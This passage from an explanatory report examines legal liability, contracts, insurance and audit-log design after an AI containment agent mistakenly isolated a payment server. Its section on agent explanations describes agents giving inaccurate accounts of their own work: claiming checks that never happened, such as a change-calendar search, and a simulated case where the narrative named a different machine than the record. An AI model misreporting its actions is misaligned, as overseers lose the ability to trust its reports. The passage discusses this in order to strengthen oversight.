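Both laws place the duty at a level above Osei and the head of payments. A board that approves the use of a containment agent without asking what it may isolate would struggle to argue that the night shift was responsible. Hiring an outside provider does not transfer the duty either, because under DORA financial firms remain fully responsible for compliance when they rely on technology suppliers.

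The false isolation might be reportable, even though no intruder was involved. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss. Six hours without payments could meet that test. The firm should count the reporting deadline from when the agent or Osei cut off the server, because a regulator may not accept that the firm became aware of the incident only when managers arrived for work.

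An agent can help meet these deadlines. In Fatouros and colleagues' design, each finding lists the regulations that may apply to it, and the reporting agent uses the list to draft a DORA notification. An analyst must countersign the draft, and anything that binds the institution before a regulator needs a named approver.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI comparable to the EU's AI Act. Responsibility for a false isolation depends mainly on contracts, negligence law and the rules of each sector. Federal guidance, including NIST's on incident response, is mostly voluntary. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The draft covers the use of AI in cyber defence.

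The same month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. The principles include human oversight and safeguards that let a process fail safely. They are better suited to a factory's safety controller than to a payment server, but a company that ignored them might have to explain why after an accident.

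A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Once CISA's implementing rule takes effect, a 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours.

Two well-known cases against individual security chiefs concerned disclosure, not containment. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a breach. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over the company's statements about its security, and dropped the case in November 2025. Neither case involved an AI agent, but the cases suggest that honestly recording the mistaken isolation of a system carries less personal risk than trying to hide it.

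### Contracts and insurance

Contracts will usually decide who pays. Suppose the firm pays the vendor £60,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The firm could recover at most a fifth of its £300,000 loss, and less if the contract also excludes lost profits, as many software contracts do.

A dispute over the CrowdStrike outage is testing contractual limits on liability. Delta Air Lines sued the company in 2024 and put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had written that its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to go ahead, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was at fault. Contractual caps often do not apply to gross negligence. Delta also argued that it had turned off automatic updates and received the faulty file anyway.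 A customer might make a similar argument if a vendor changed an agent's model without notice.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company cannot use it to recover lost sales.

The firm therefore has to negotiate for what it needs. The amended Article 25 of the AI Act contains a useful list of what to request, although it applies only to high-risk systems. When a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The firm could ask its vendor for the same things, plus notice of model changes and the right to keep an old version while it retests.

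Under Article 25, the original provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A firm that ignored such a term and put an ordinary agent in charge of a safety controller could take on a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

Following NIST's advice on outside providers, the contract with Osei's employer should state whether its analysts may isolate PAY-2. It should also state who pays for a reasonable mistake. If the provider had to pay for every false isolation but no missed attacks, its analysts would have a strong reason to refuse to isolate systems, whereas paying only for missed attacks would encourage them to isolate systems too readily. A fairer term would make the provider liable only if its analyst skipped a step in the agreed procedure.

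Model developers are the hardest party to hold accountable, because the firm usually has no contract with them. EU rules require developers of the most capable models to assign responsibility for large-scale risks internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These roles do not cover a customer's payment server, but the firm could copy them. Its board would oversee the risk, the head of payments would own it, the SOC manager would monitor it, and internal auditors would check that the other three had done their work.

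Insurance may cover less than the firm expects. M&S received £100 million after a real intrusion, but some policies pay for a precautionary shutdown only if an attack occurred or a senior officer approved the step. An action taken by an agent, or by a contractor at 2:30 a.m., might not qualify. Many policies also cover lost income only after a waiting period. If the firm's is eight hours, the insurer would pay nothing for income lost in the six-hour outage of PAY-2. The firm should show its matrix to the insurer before the policy begins and ask in writing how it would treat a false isolation.

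### What the audit log must contain

Each of these disputes depends on what people and software did that night. The firm's evidence is its uneditable log, so the log has to cover more than the agent's tool calls.

| Entry | For the isolation of PAY-2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Every result the agent had received, and the exact screen shown to Osei | Was the decision reasonable at the time? |
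| Evidence out of reach | The change calendar, which the agent had no permission to read | Who left out a relevant source? |
| Versions | The model, instructions, tool list and matrix row in force | Had anything changed since the last test? |
| Authority | The head of payments' grant, the provider's contract and Osei's role | Could Osei isolate this server? |
| Approver | Osei's login, the answer and reason, and the times of opening and answering | Did a person review the request? |
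| Action | The exact command and the asset number | Did the software isolate the machine that Osei approved? |
| Result | When traffic stopped, who released the server and when payments resumed | How long did the harm last? |

Published designs supply most of these entries. Vallabhaneni and colleagues log the state of the network, the chosen action, the time and the version of the decision-making software. The firm has to add the approver and the result. The authority entry draws on Surapani and colleagues, who ask whose authority an agent is exercising, for what task and through which chain of delegation. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

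Fatouros and colleagues log every prompt, search, tool call, approval and refused request. They add corrections as new entries that point to the original. To limit the spread of sensitive data, their findings refer to evidence where possible instead of copying it. This is sensible, but a reference is useless once its source is deleted. If the firewall deletes its logs after 30 days and the dispute begins after 60, the firm can no longer show what Osei saw. The firm should preserve the evidence behind every containment action for as long as a claim is possible.

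Neither the vendor nor the outside provider should hold the only copy of the log, because either could end up in a dispute with the firm. The agent's login should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Fatouros and colleagues propose a useful test of whether someone can find the cause of a failed task from the log in under five minutes, but they have not yet run it.

### Why the agent's explanation is weaker evidence

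The agent also writes an explanation for its request, and a reviewer in a hurry may read that first. In Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system, one component chooses each step, and a separate language model writes the explanation that the analyst reads. That explanation can be clear and plausible without describing how the first component made its choice.

An agent that uses one model for both jobs has a similar weakness. Its explanation is also generated text, and can omit what influenced the request or describe checks that never took place. In the simulated incident with two remote-access gateways, an agent's narrative and its formal record named different machines.

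Suppose the agent wrote that no maintenance was scheduled on PAY-2, but the tool log shows that it never searched the change calendar and had no permission to do so. Reviewers who read only the agent's statement would think the request was careful and Osei was unlucky. With the log, they would see that the agent had no basis for the claim and would turn to whoever decided that it could work without the calendar.

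Explanations are still worth keeping because they give a reviewer specific claims to check against the log. People's explanations need the same caution. A reason that Osei enters before pressing "isolate" is better evidence than one written the next morning, when the harm from the mistake is known.

The firm also needs the log to prove the vendor's part in the outage. To show that the old model would have given 35%, the firm must have saved the exact evidence and instructions the agent received, and must still be able to run the old model. Vendors and model developers retire old versions, so the contract should require the vendor to keep each version available for a fixed period after replacing it.
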